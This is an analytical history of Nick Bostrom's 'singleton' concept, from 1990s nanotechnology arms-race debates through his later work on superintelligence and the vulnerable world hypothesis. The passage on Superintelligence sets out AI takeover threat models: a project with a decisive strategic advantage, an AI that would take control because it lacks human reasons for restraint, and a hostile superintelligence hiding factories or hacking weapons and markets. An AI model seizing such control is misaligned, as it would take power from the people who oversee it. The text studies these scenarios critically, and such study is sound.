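Others in the Foresight Institute's circle were considering the same military questions in 1997. *Nano-tech: Is small scary?* recounts that in 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Foresight conference that molecular manufacturing could change the balance of power even more radically than nuclear weapons. He also feared that badly informed restrictions would give a lasting advantage to those who ignored them.

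*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), written for the institute's conference that year, starts from Drexler's books but disagrees with Bostrom about the first power to master nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that being early would be very expensive, so even an enormous effort would gain a country a few years at most. In that time it would have to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from arising. He thought no nation was likely to have so decisive a lead. Nuclear weapons would deter a leading country until nanotechnology was very refined, and leaders of democracies would probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He expected several states to acquire the technology at about the same time.

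He did not find this reassuring. In his terms, an arms race is unstable if building faster than a rival brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if acting first does. He expected molecular manufacturing to cause both kinds of instability.

The arms race would be unstable because factories would grow exponentially. Gubrud supposed that replicating machinery might copy itself in about 15 minutes, so a country that started one generation late would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. A head start of *d* minutes would put one side ahead by a factor of 2^(d/15), which is 16 for a one-hour head start and about 1,000 for two and a half hours. The race would slow only when both sides began to run out of matter or energy, perhaps within a day. A late starter with equal resources could then catch up, so the leader would have a huge advantage for a few hours and be strongly tempted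 to use it.

A crisis would be unstable because the two sides' machines would be mixed together in places that nobody owned. Missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because they were hard to find. In an ocean full of tiny sensors and weapons they could no longer hide, and every defender would have an enemy close by. If all the attackers struck at once, the defenders' warning could travel no faster than light. As each side added machines, the distances between them would shrink, leaving less time to respond. Gubrud saw the same danger in orbit, where beam weapons might strike at or near the speed of light.

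Gubrud's argument unexpectedly helps Bostrom's case. Feynman might have been right that nobody would gain a safe lead, but Bostrom had said that Feynman would still need to show that a balance could be stable, and Gubrud gave reasons why it would not be. Gubrud considered whether enormous nuclear arsenals, possibly with millions of warheads, could restore deterrence, but concluded that this balance of terror would be far more terrifying and perhaps still unstable.

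Gubrud conceded that a ban on nanotechnology weapons was easy to dismiss as impractical and unverifiable, but he thought arms control could still achieve a great deal if countries were willing to cooperate. The greatest threat would come from large numbers of weapons, and countries could let others verify that they were not building them up. He wanted countries to start before an arms race began, by banning weapons in space, continuing nuclear disarmament and agreeing on who owns the resources of space and the sea. But by his own figures, a country could go from a small stock of replicators to an overwhelming arsenal within hours, which would leave almost no time to organise a response after inspectors discovered the build-up.

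He thought a weak agreement would collapse in the first serious crisis if countries kept separate armies and went on threatening each other. He concluded that they would ultimately need an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". He was wary of a world government that could become a tyranny, so he wanted nations to agree on common laws but keep control of their local affairs. He did not explain who would command the system's forces, or what they should do about a powerful country that refused to join. Bostrom had said on 5 September that such a country should be disarmed.

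## How did Bostrom arrive at the singleton?

By September 1997, Bostrom had argued for a dominant coalition that would disarm outsiders and keep dangerous nanotechnology from them. On 8 September 1998, he told the Extropians list that he had defined a general term, "singleton", as "a power which does not face any external competition". Only physical nature and its own standards would limit its actions. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future".

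Yudkowsky had called Bostrom's idea a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom replied that this could be misleading, because a singleton might choose to have fierce competition inside it. Yudkowsky evidently knew of the idea already, so it must be older than Bostrom's message. Bostrom also gave the web address of a "bulky but very unfinished" paper about it, which in November he still hoped to finish over Christmas.

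He does not seem to have published that paper. It may have developed from the one on nanotechnology and strategy that he planned in 1997, but he does not say so in either of his 1998 messages about the draft.

### Two technologies, one lead

Bostrom posted his definition during a discussion of superintelligence, not weapons. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted that people would soon create minds more intelligent than their own, and that nobody could foresee the world afterwards. He called this event the singularity, a term unrelated to "singleton". Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and members of the Extropians list then discussed it from 6 to 20 September.

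Bostrom was one of the thirteen, and in his comment he named superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important future technologies. He did not know which would come first, but he believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence could quickly work out how to build assemblers. Assemblers could build computers more powerful than a human brain, and programmers could then try neural networks or simulated evolution on them until something intelligent emerged. He guessed that this might take only a few years. If the software proved too difficult, people could copy outstanding human minds into the machines and run them faster, which is called uploading.

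With nanotechnology alone, human engineers would still have to design every complicated machine, and Bostrom expected several years to pass before assemblers made most goods. Superintelligence without nanotechnology could change the world very quickly, though it could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

Bostrom (1997) also expressed part of this view in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, where he wrote that if strong nanotechnology is feasible, "almost everything will be possible", including superhuman AI, uploading and probes that copy themselves as they spread through space. He revised the essay in October 1997 and September 1998, so he may have written the passage after the summer's debate about nanopowers.

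This reasoning makes the forecast of a single winner less dependent on Drexler's machines. In 1997 Feynman had conceded that a superintelligence would move quickly through the stages of nanotechnology that human engineers would have to work through slowly. If assemblers also lead to superintelligence, a laboratory that is first in either field may soon be first in both. The weak point is the step from fast hardware to intelligence, which Bostrom called an intuition. Neural networks have since produced powerful AI, but they run on conventional chips and were developed without assemblers.

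In the comment on Vinge, Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several independent competing agents after the singularity. He thought the values of whoever created the first superintelligence could determine what became of all the matter within reach. He described possible futures as "tracks", each leading to a world arranged according to one set of values. A singleton would settle which track civilisation took, so its creators' values mattered a great deal.

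### Efficiency and the race into space

On 22 November 1998, Bostrom was still looking for "a really good definition" of a singleton. He told the list that a singleton did not need to be one mind and could contain many independent ones. The idea had more to do with "global efficiency", and he took his example of an inefficient world from *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 paper by Hanson about colonising space.

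In Bostrom's accounts of Hanson's model, the matter and energy of space belong to nobody, so whoever arrives first can take them. Competition favours colonists who spend everything they have on sending out more probes. Suppose one of their colonies founds four new ones each round, while a colony that keeps half its resources for other purposes founds two. After ten rounds, the first has about a million descendants and the second about a thousand. While empty space remains, most settlers will be descended from those who cared only about expansion, and they will use up the resources they were competing for.

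In 1997 Bostrom had told Feynman that "half the universe" was the prize for defeating a rival. Hanson's model gave him a further reason to worry about rivals, since they could waste the prize even if they never fought. A singleton could avoid the waste by dividing the territory beforehand.

Bostrom admitted that he had not said what a singleton would be efficient at. It could adopt almost any goal, including leaving people free to pursue their own. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, thought this already had a name, "noncoercive world government", and suggested that the phrase sounded odd because Bostrom wanted things that were hard to combine (McCluskey, 1998).

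Bostrom answered with the example of a society of uploads. A singleton could arrange their world so that they were physically unable to injure or rob one another, or to forcibly stop others from forming voluntary communities. His "Safe Libertarian Future" of 1997 worked in much the same way. The protection resembles an ideal active shield because it prevents attacks without threatening punishment. But it only partly answers McCluskey, because someone has to decide what counts as harm or property before building those decisions into the world, and an upload who disagrees cannot break the rules or leave.

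Efficiency was also a poor test of whether a singleton existed. A wasteful dictator who ruled everyone would face no external competition and so satisfy the September definition. Bostrom later replaced efficiency with the ability to coordinate, which even a wasteful ruler might have.

### When the weapon comes before the shield

Bostrom (2002) returned to the dangers of nanotechnology in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. As a starting point for discussion, he ranked the sudden disasters that could cause extinction roughly by probability, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Nuclear war was second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Accidental gray goo was only sixth, since engineers could take many precautions against it.

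Bostrom put misuse first because a destructive nanobot seemed considerably easier to develop than an effective defence. He described the defence as "a global nanotech immune system, an 'active shield'" and cited *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had expected the leading force to have such a large head start that its shield would win. Bostrom instead expected a "period of vulnerability" when the weapon was possible but the shield was not ready. He did not calculate how long it would last, and he later listed the relative difficulty of the two designs among the things a forecaster would need to know.

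Bostrom thought that even a working shield would not end the danger, because states with nanotechnology might still have an arms race. He relied on Gubrud's argument that molecular manufacturing would give states an incentive both to build weapons faster and to strike first.

Bostrom then described a scenario in which he thought a country or coalition should be prepared to use force. In this scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a fairly general assembler. Scientists can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than an immune system, and designs for them may be on the Internet. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon catch up. Sooner or later a rogue state, a hate group or a lone individual will release something that destroys the biosphere.

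In this case he saw no option except to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable defences were in place. Countries could keep assemblers but would agree to limit their use and submit to thorough monitoring. The coalition would first try to persuade or pressure countries that refused. If that failed, it could threaten them and eventually attack. Bostrom wrote that a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", even if the country had attacked nobody. The attackers should use no more force than they needed, and might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom would have had little say in the decision.

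The demand for monitoring is milder than the general disarmament of outsiders that Bostrom had wanted in 1997. The argument is persuasive if all its suppositions are true, but no government could know that they were. It would have conflicting estimates from its own scientists and incomplete intelligence about foreign laboratories. The target might reasonably see the demand as a bid for supremacy, hide its work and speed it up. If the target had nuclear weapons, the strike could itself start a catastrophe. Bostrom wanted people to discuss such cases early because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger demonstrated, and in this case the demonstration might kill everyone. Early discussion could also let other countries agree on what evidence would justify an attack, a decision his example leaves to the attackers.

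### Choosing which invention comes first

In the same paper Bostrom proposed a less violent policy, "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial value, but that governments and researchers could influence when it arrived. He argued that they should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests while slowing work on biological weapons.

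For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities became available to "many independent powers". That wording allows one power, or a few, to have those capabilities earlier. The defenders would need them earlier, because under Drexler's plan they test a shield by inventing weapons against it. Bostrom's preferred sequence therefore includes a period when someone has the weapons but hasn't finished the shield.

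Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Superintelligence could help design the defence and so shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous however hurriedly people build it.

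Bostrom's two policies are in some tension. A ban can save the ozone layer even if a few people evade it, but a single evasion could be fatal if the banned product is a destructive replicator. He wrote that a completely watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult "with lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance". Yet in his example of the first assembler, the coalition has to enforce an almost watertight ban until the shield is ready. This would be easier with fewer independent powers and much more surveillance.

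Bostrom came close to that conclusion in 2002. He recommended moving gradually from national strength to an "integrated international security system" that could prevent arms races and the spread of weapons, which is essentially Gubrud's remedy of 1997. He did not call this system a singleton, and he left others to choose the policies for achieving it. His list of existential risks also included a stable world government that stopped progress and a repressive one that allowed only a small part of what was possible.

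### A reason that never expires

The word "singleton" appears in *Existential Risks* only in the appendix, where Bostrom discussed evolution. He gave the full argument in a longer paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which had circulated in draft since May 2001. There he imagined competition gradually eliminating everything that people value while technology continued to advance.

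In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads save effort by hiring specialist modules for arithmetic, writing and decision-making, until no complete mind remains. The economy is richer and more intricate than ever, but it may contain nobody who is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers are conscious, but those who enjoy music, friendship or games lose out to those who never stop working. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so such changes might happen far faster than biological evolution.

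Bostrom called the losing side "eudaemonic" agents, meaning those that stay conscious and keep interests outside work. He considered preventing their competitors from arising, but this would require a static society without experiments. Some people alive today would also choose to become such competitors. He preferred to change what it takes to succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support the eudaemonic way of life.

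Bostrom gave three reasons why he thought a free market would not protect eudaemonic agents. More productive agents might steal from them or buy favourable laws. Over very long periods, eudaemonic agents might also change their values or have descendants who did not share them. And although millions of people might want such agents to exist in the distant future, each could leave somebody else to pay for it.

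A single country could not solve the problem with taxes if it had to compete with others. If efficient agents grew by 10 percent a year and eudaemonic ones by 5 percent, starting from equal numbers, the efficient agents would outnumber the others by about 105 to one after a century. A tax and subsidy that brought both growth rates to 7.5 percent would prevent this inside the country. But a neighbour that began with the same mixed population and did not intervene would be about five times as large after a century, so selection would continue between countries. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no neighbours to overtake it.

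The conclusion depends on whether defence is much easier than attack, an old question in the debate about shields. If it is, as Drexler hoped it would be with active shields, a country that falls behind economically can survive. In 1997 Bostrom had argued that a territory surrounded by equally advanced enemies would eventually lose. If he was wrong about that, a small eudaemonic country might last indefinitely behind its shield. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the shield would not stop others from claiming and using up the rest of the universe, and the country's share would keep shrinking.

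Bostrom also considered whether a war could end tolerably without anyone creating a singleton first. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and let others verify the commitment by examining their minds. Eudaemonic agents could then join the side that went on to win and be safe afterwards. This would prevent the falling-out after victory that threatened the coalition he described in 1997. But the resulting alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and he thought it better to create one without a war.

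Bostrom argued that nobody had good grounds for confidence that evolution would go well, though he did not claim that it would go badly. A coalition that used force to keep assemblers away from other countries could relax its controls once a shield was ready. But if evolution does go badly by default, a singleton managing it and the race for space could never safely step down, because neither problem has a comparable end date.

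### The definition of 2005

Bostrom (2005) brought these arguments together in a short note, *What is a Singleton?* He now applied the term to the world order as a whole, which is a singleton if only one agency makes decisions at the top. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. According to a footnote, the note writes up informal remarks that he published in 2002, most likely the appendix to *Existential Risks*.

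He listed two powers the agency would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

| | September 1998 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A power | A world order with one highest agency |
| Rivals | None outside | None outside, and it can prevent threats from inside |
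| Other powers | Unspecified | Control over major features of its domain |
| Forecast | A permanent one will form in the "non-distant future" | One will form eventually, and might be permanent |

The new definition requires more power than the old one. A ruler without foreign enemies who could not prevent a revolution would have counted as a singleton in 1998 but not in 2005. A world government would not count either if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth. Several singletons could exist in the universe only if they were too far apart to affect one another.

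Bostrom was much more flexible about the form a singleton could take. His examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an upload that improved its own mind until it could dominate the world. A superintelligent singleton might be almost unnoticeable, keeping the peace in the background while its inhabitants lived as they liked. A singleton might even arise from all advanced cultures coming to share the same basic values, since Bostrom was willing to call the cultures and their values together an "agency".

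A moral code could also become a singleton by enforcing itself. Its followers would treat one another better than they treated outsiders. Suppose that following the code costs a person c, and that good treatment from everyone would be worth b. If a share p of the population already follows it, joining pays when

p × b > c

If the benefit of being treated well by everyone is five times the burden of following the code, joining becomes worthwhile once a fifth of the population has joined, and the code can then spread to everybody. Bostrom added that people would have to be able to check who was complying, and that the code would have to be detailed enough to coordinate the whole world.

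In Bostrom's account, these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Such a broad category is useful for comparing very long-term futures, where a republic and a machine might both prevent an arms race. It is less useful to someone choosing between them, who will care far more about whether the agency is a parliament or a tyrant.

### What one agency could solve, and what it could ruin

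Bostrom named four kinds of problem that a singleton could solve. The first was arms races, including races for nanotechnology weapons, for which he cited Gubrud. The second was Hanson's race into space. The third was extreme inequality, which might follow if one state, group or person gained a decisive lead through superintelligence or nanotechnology and used it to harm everybody else or take enormous resources. The fourth was harmful evolution.

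The winner in the inequality example might become a singleton, so Bostrom was recommending one singleton as protection against another. If countries created a common authority before any of them had a decisive lead, they could agree to share the benefits, whereas the first nanopower of the 1997 debate would have no need to bargain once it had won. But countries would have to agree while they were still rivals, and a country that expected to win would have the least reason to sign.

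Bostrom weighed these advantages against the danger that the singleton would be a bad one. If one state among many goes wrong, the whole civilisation does not. Other states may overtake the failing one or intervene, its people can emigrate, and foreign ideas and technology can reach those who stay. Its neighbours' success may inspire a reform or a revolution. None of this could help the subjects of a bad singleton. In 1997, Adams had raised a similar objection to a single global immune system, warning that one defeat would end everything.

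Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by maintaining different kinds of society within itself. This variety would help a singleton that made honest mistakes, because it could see which societies did better. But like the manufactured diversity he had proposed to Finney in 1997, it would not protect anyone from a singleton that had turned bad.

Bostrom also mentioned the drawbacks of extra bureaucracy and the risk of war if one nation tried to create a singleton by force while others were still powerful. Trying to prevent a singleton, he added, could sometimes have drawbacks and risks too. The note gives no way to weigh these dangers against the benefits, and he said only that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

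### The singleton hypothesis

The "singleton hypothesis" is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not", but he had dropped his 1998 suggestion that a singleton would form fairly soon.

Bostrom's historical evidence was the growth of social organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He took this history from *Nonzero*, a book by the journalist Robert Wright, and argued that continuing the trend leads to a singleton. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he called Wright's case persuasive, but also cited the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould for an opposing view of progress.

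The trend is real, but it is weak evidence for the last step, to a fully united world. Societies often united to fight or trade with other societies, and a world about to unite completely would have no outsiders to provide that pressure. Large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires dissolved. Bostrom could reply that these new states belong to a common organisation, but that organisation cannot overrule its strongest members.

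Bostrom thought that technology could help a singleton to form and to last. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would make a central power stronger, though cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder. Worsening coordination problems could win public support for a singleton, particularly after a catastrophe. He noted that both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars.

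A singleton could also form through a decisive technological lead, and Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation* on this point. An agency far ahead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in fields that mattered for its security. Drexler had predicted in 1986 that his leading force would do the same, and used this to explain how a shield could face only weak attackers. Bostrom applied the idea to how a world order might begin.

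The hypothesis could prove false if independent colonies spread through space before anyone could govern them. In a note to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposed that a singleton could give every colonist it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. It could delay large-scale colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably. This would keep the civilisation united across distances too great to police, but it would require deciding in advance what even its most distant descendants could want.

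### Shield and singleton compared

| | Active shield | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop hostile replicators | To pursue whatever goals its highest agency has |
| Scope | In most proposals, the whole Earth | Every place from which a rival could threaten it |
| Control | One state, a coalition or several independent owners | One highest agency, which may represent many people |
| Duration | As long as somebody could make dangerous replicators | Possibly forever |

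A shield that could recognise only replicators would not make its owner a singleton, since the owner could neither collect taxes nor stop an army. If the shield could disarm any attacker, its owner would have the first of Bostrom's two powers and could probably acquire the second. Several countries could maintain overlapping shields and remain fully independent, as Sandberg had wanted in 1997. A singleton could also exist without a shield, for example if everyone obeyed a moral code and there were no attackers to defend against.

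The version of Bostrom's singleton closest to Drexler's active shields is a nearly invisible superintelligence that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone. Drexler wanted built-in constraints to limit what a shield could do, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence would limit itself, and by definition nobody else would be strong enough to hold it to those limits.

Bostrom's citations show that he drew on Drexler, Gubrud and Hanson. He used Drexler's term "active shield" in 2002 and cited him on the decisive lead in 2005. He cited Gubrud on arms races in both years, and he used Hanson's colonisation model in every version of the argument from November 1998 onwards. He also worked closely with people from the nanotechnology debate, as the acknowledgments in *Existential Risks* show. He presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April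 2001, thanked Adams, Freitas, Gubrud and Hanson for comments, and mentioned discussions with Joy.

Bostrom did not write in any of these works that the shield had given him the idea of a singleton. In 2002 he discussed shields and singletons in separate parts of the same paper, and in 2005 he did not mention shields. Some influence is likely, because he was arguing about a global immune system and a dominant nanopower a year before his earliest known definition of a singleton. The unfinished paper of 1998 would be the best place to look for a direct connection.

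## Does the case for a single protector hold without nanotechnology?

By 2005 Bostrom had defined the singleton in general terms, but molecular nanotechnology was still one of his main examples of how one might begin. He later made the case in two ways that do not depend on nanotechnology. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to decide the future. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considered what civilisation would need in order to survive if an invention of any kind made mass destruction easy.

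### Lead time and transition time

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. The book compares the front-runner's lead over the next project with the length of the "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more intelligent than any person.

Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and the transition takes six weeks. It finishes about four and a half months before its rival begins, and for all that time a superintelligence faces a competitor with roughly human-level AI. If the lead is the same but the transition takes thirty years, the leader is only one-sixtieth of the way ahead. Assume for illustration that AI becomes a thousand times as capable over the transition, growing at a steady percentage rate. A lead L in a longer transition T then makes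 the leader more capable than its rival by a factor of

1000^(L/T)

Six months in thirty years gives a factor of about 1.12, or 12 percent. Few governments would risk a war for that.

Bostrom estimated likely leads from six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first astronaut. The slower country was one to 60 months behind. Leads like these would probably be decisive if the transition took days or weeks, but not if it took decades.

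A transition of about a year could end with one project far ahead or with several close together. In Bostrom's example, the leader again starts six months before its rival, so their transitions overlap. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

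Bostrom expressed the growth of an AI's intelligence I as

dI/dt = O/R

where O is the effort and skill applied to improving it and R is its resistance to improvement. In one illustration, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and R falls in proportion as I rises. After the crossover, the AI's own growing contribution shortens the next doubling to 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in about 18 months.

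In this model, a six-month lead can give a much larger advantage after the crossover than before it. Well before the crossover, the leader is only 26 percent more capable than its rival. When the leader has grown a thousandfold since the crossover, its rival has grown less than fourfold, so the leader is about 260 times as capable. But this result depends on assuming that improvement keeps getting easier. If R stayed constant and the AI did all the work, both projects would grow exponentially and the ratio between them would never change. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration and expected physical limits to end such growth.

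Critics doubt that one project could out-invent everybody else. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, summarises their view that AI will advance continuously in many places, as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, and that coalitions will form against any leader. Kokotajlo disagreed, though in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. He took a "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, so six months would equal 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. A country 50 years ahead in the nineteenth century could defeat most others, but one five years ahead often could not.

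The size of the project matters too. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still have only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. Leading AI developers now spend many times that budget and would need a smaller productivity increase to reach the same share, but governments could still seize their assets. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

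### Would the winner take over?

A project could have a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom, like Finney in 1997, compares this to the United States, which had a monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 and did not attempt conquest. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and no great power could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted.

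Bostrom gave several reasons why people might hold back in such a position. They usually value a second fortune less than the first. They may have moral rules against conquest, or fear that a revolution will not go as planned. They also have to trust one another. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who might be excluded later has a reason to keep the existing rules.

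An AI that held the advantage itself might have none of these reasons for holding back. It could value a second fortune as much as the first, and as a single agent it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. Bostrom therefore thought such an AI was more likely than a human government to take control, if control would help it achieve its goals.

For people deciding whether to take over, the harm it would cause may matter most. Conquest by nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people even if it had succeeded. Bostrom imagined a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without injuring anyone, and thought a first strike would then be much more tempting. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), an essay on a forecast he helped to write, Scott Alexander similarly suggests that a superintelligence might allow "a bloodless regime change". He also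 shares Drexler's worry that a rival might attack before the leader had its decisive weapon.

Bostrom's argument no longer needed nanotechnology, but some of his examples still used it. In one, a hostile superintelligence carries out a two-stage attack much like the one Kurzweil had described in 2006, except that the factories it hides everywhere produce nerve gas or tiny robots. Bostrom also suggested that a superintelligence could hack weapons, manipulate markets and influence politics, which need no new physical technology.

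Some AI forecasters still assume that superintelligence would quickly produce advanced nanotechnology. In an essay summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argue that such predictions often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious study of how hard the machines are to build. They propose using exploratory engineering, the approach Drexler used to argue for assemblers. If they are right, a leader in AI might have superintelligence for some time before it could disarm anyone, and rivals could use that time to catch up or attack.

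### Inventions that nobody can take back

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what might go wrong without a single protector, rather than who could take control. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physics happens to rule this out, but nobody knew that in advance.

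Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By "devastation" Bostrom meant an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

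He distinguished four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
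| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even a well-coordinated world would use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth |

Bostrom's 1997 example of a fanatic with a sprayer of replicators is a Type 1 danger. Gubrud's arms race between replicating factories is Type 2a, and the paper lists atomically precise manufacturing among the technologies that might create a Type 2a danger. Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation* on a side issue, the chance that new technology could make land valuable enough to fight over, and thanked Drexler for comments. These links document the nanotechnology debate's influence, but the hypothesis would stand even if assemblers proved impossible.

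Bostrom considered two milder remedies inadequate. As in 2002, he favoured delaying particular inventions but thought a general halt unrealistic. He also thought changing people's motives would help little against Type 1 dangers, because one destructive person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He guessed that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

The remaining options were preventive policing and effective global governance. Police would have to be able to catch anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance would have to restrain states even when they believed their vital interests were at stake. Some dangers would require both. If a single laboratory could start a plague that killed billions, every country would have to police its laboratories, and some authority would have to compel any country that refused.

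This authority would have to overrule states only on the most dangerous matters, so it need not be a full singleton. Bostrom wrote that, as far as the hypothesis was concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would do, so the authority need not be a democratic world body either. Such a superpower is close to the dominant coalition he had proposed in 1997. An authority strong enough to overrule every state on weapons could probably do so on other matters too, so the difference between a limited protector and a singleton might depend on how far the protector restrained itself.

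### Watching people instead of replicators

Bostrom illustrated extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an official watches the live video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

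He supposed the system might cost about US$140 per person a year, which he put at less than 1 percent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. His percentage is right if output is adjusted for price differences between countries, but at market exchange rates the share is a little over 1 percent.

Freitas gave no price for his immune system of 10^21 monitors, but he estimated that it would use 10 gigawatts. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $4.4 billion a year, or less than a dollar per person. This leaves out the expense of inventing and building the monitors, which nobody can estimate. The Panopticon would use existing kinds of cameras, networks and software.

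| | Nanotechnology immune system | High-tech Panopticon |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches | Soil, water, air and living cells | People and what they do |
| When it acts | After someone releases a weapon | While someone is preparing one |
| Dangers covered | Mainly replicators | Many kinds of weapon |
| Cost estimate | 10 gigawatts to run, with no price | About $140 per person a year |
| Harm from a false alarm | Damage to living things or harmless machines | Arrest of an innocent person |

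An ideal immune system could leave people's private lives alone because it would only need to recognise hostile machines. The Panopticon would have to infer people's intentions from their actions, which is harder and gives its operators far more power. For Type 1 dangers with no adequate defence, Bostrom had come round to Clemmensen's 1997 view that governments would have to watch everybody.

Both systems would have to be in place before an emergency. Bostrom pointed out that a scientific paper might reveal an easy way to kill millions, and that governments might then have only days or hours to respond. He suggested building the surveillance system in advance and using only a small part of it until an emergency, but admitted that this would make oppression more likely.

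### Permanent tyranny and other objections

A system that can stop any small group from destroying a city can also stop a rebellion. Bostrom acknowledged this and repeated his 2005 concern that a bad world government might never give way to a better one. He suggested designing the system so that several independent bodies had to consent before anyone could use it, and each official saw only the information they needed. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic.

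These replies reduce the danger, but his comparison of the risks still has a problem. His threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, while a world tyranny with perfect surveillance might last forever and could be an existential catastrophe under his own 2002 definition. A modest reduction in the chance of a recoverable disaster would not justify even a small increase in the chance of a permanent one. The case for the Panopticon is much stronger if the black ball would kill everyone.

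Sceptics can also doubt that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom left this open, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. No civilisation appears to have destroyed itself through its own inventions, but that is limited evidence about inventions nobody has made. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen described roughly the opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, which he called the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its end nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or world government. Nielsen had long assumed this himself but had come to doubt it.

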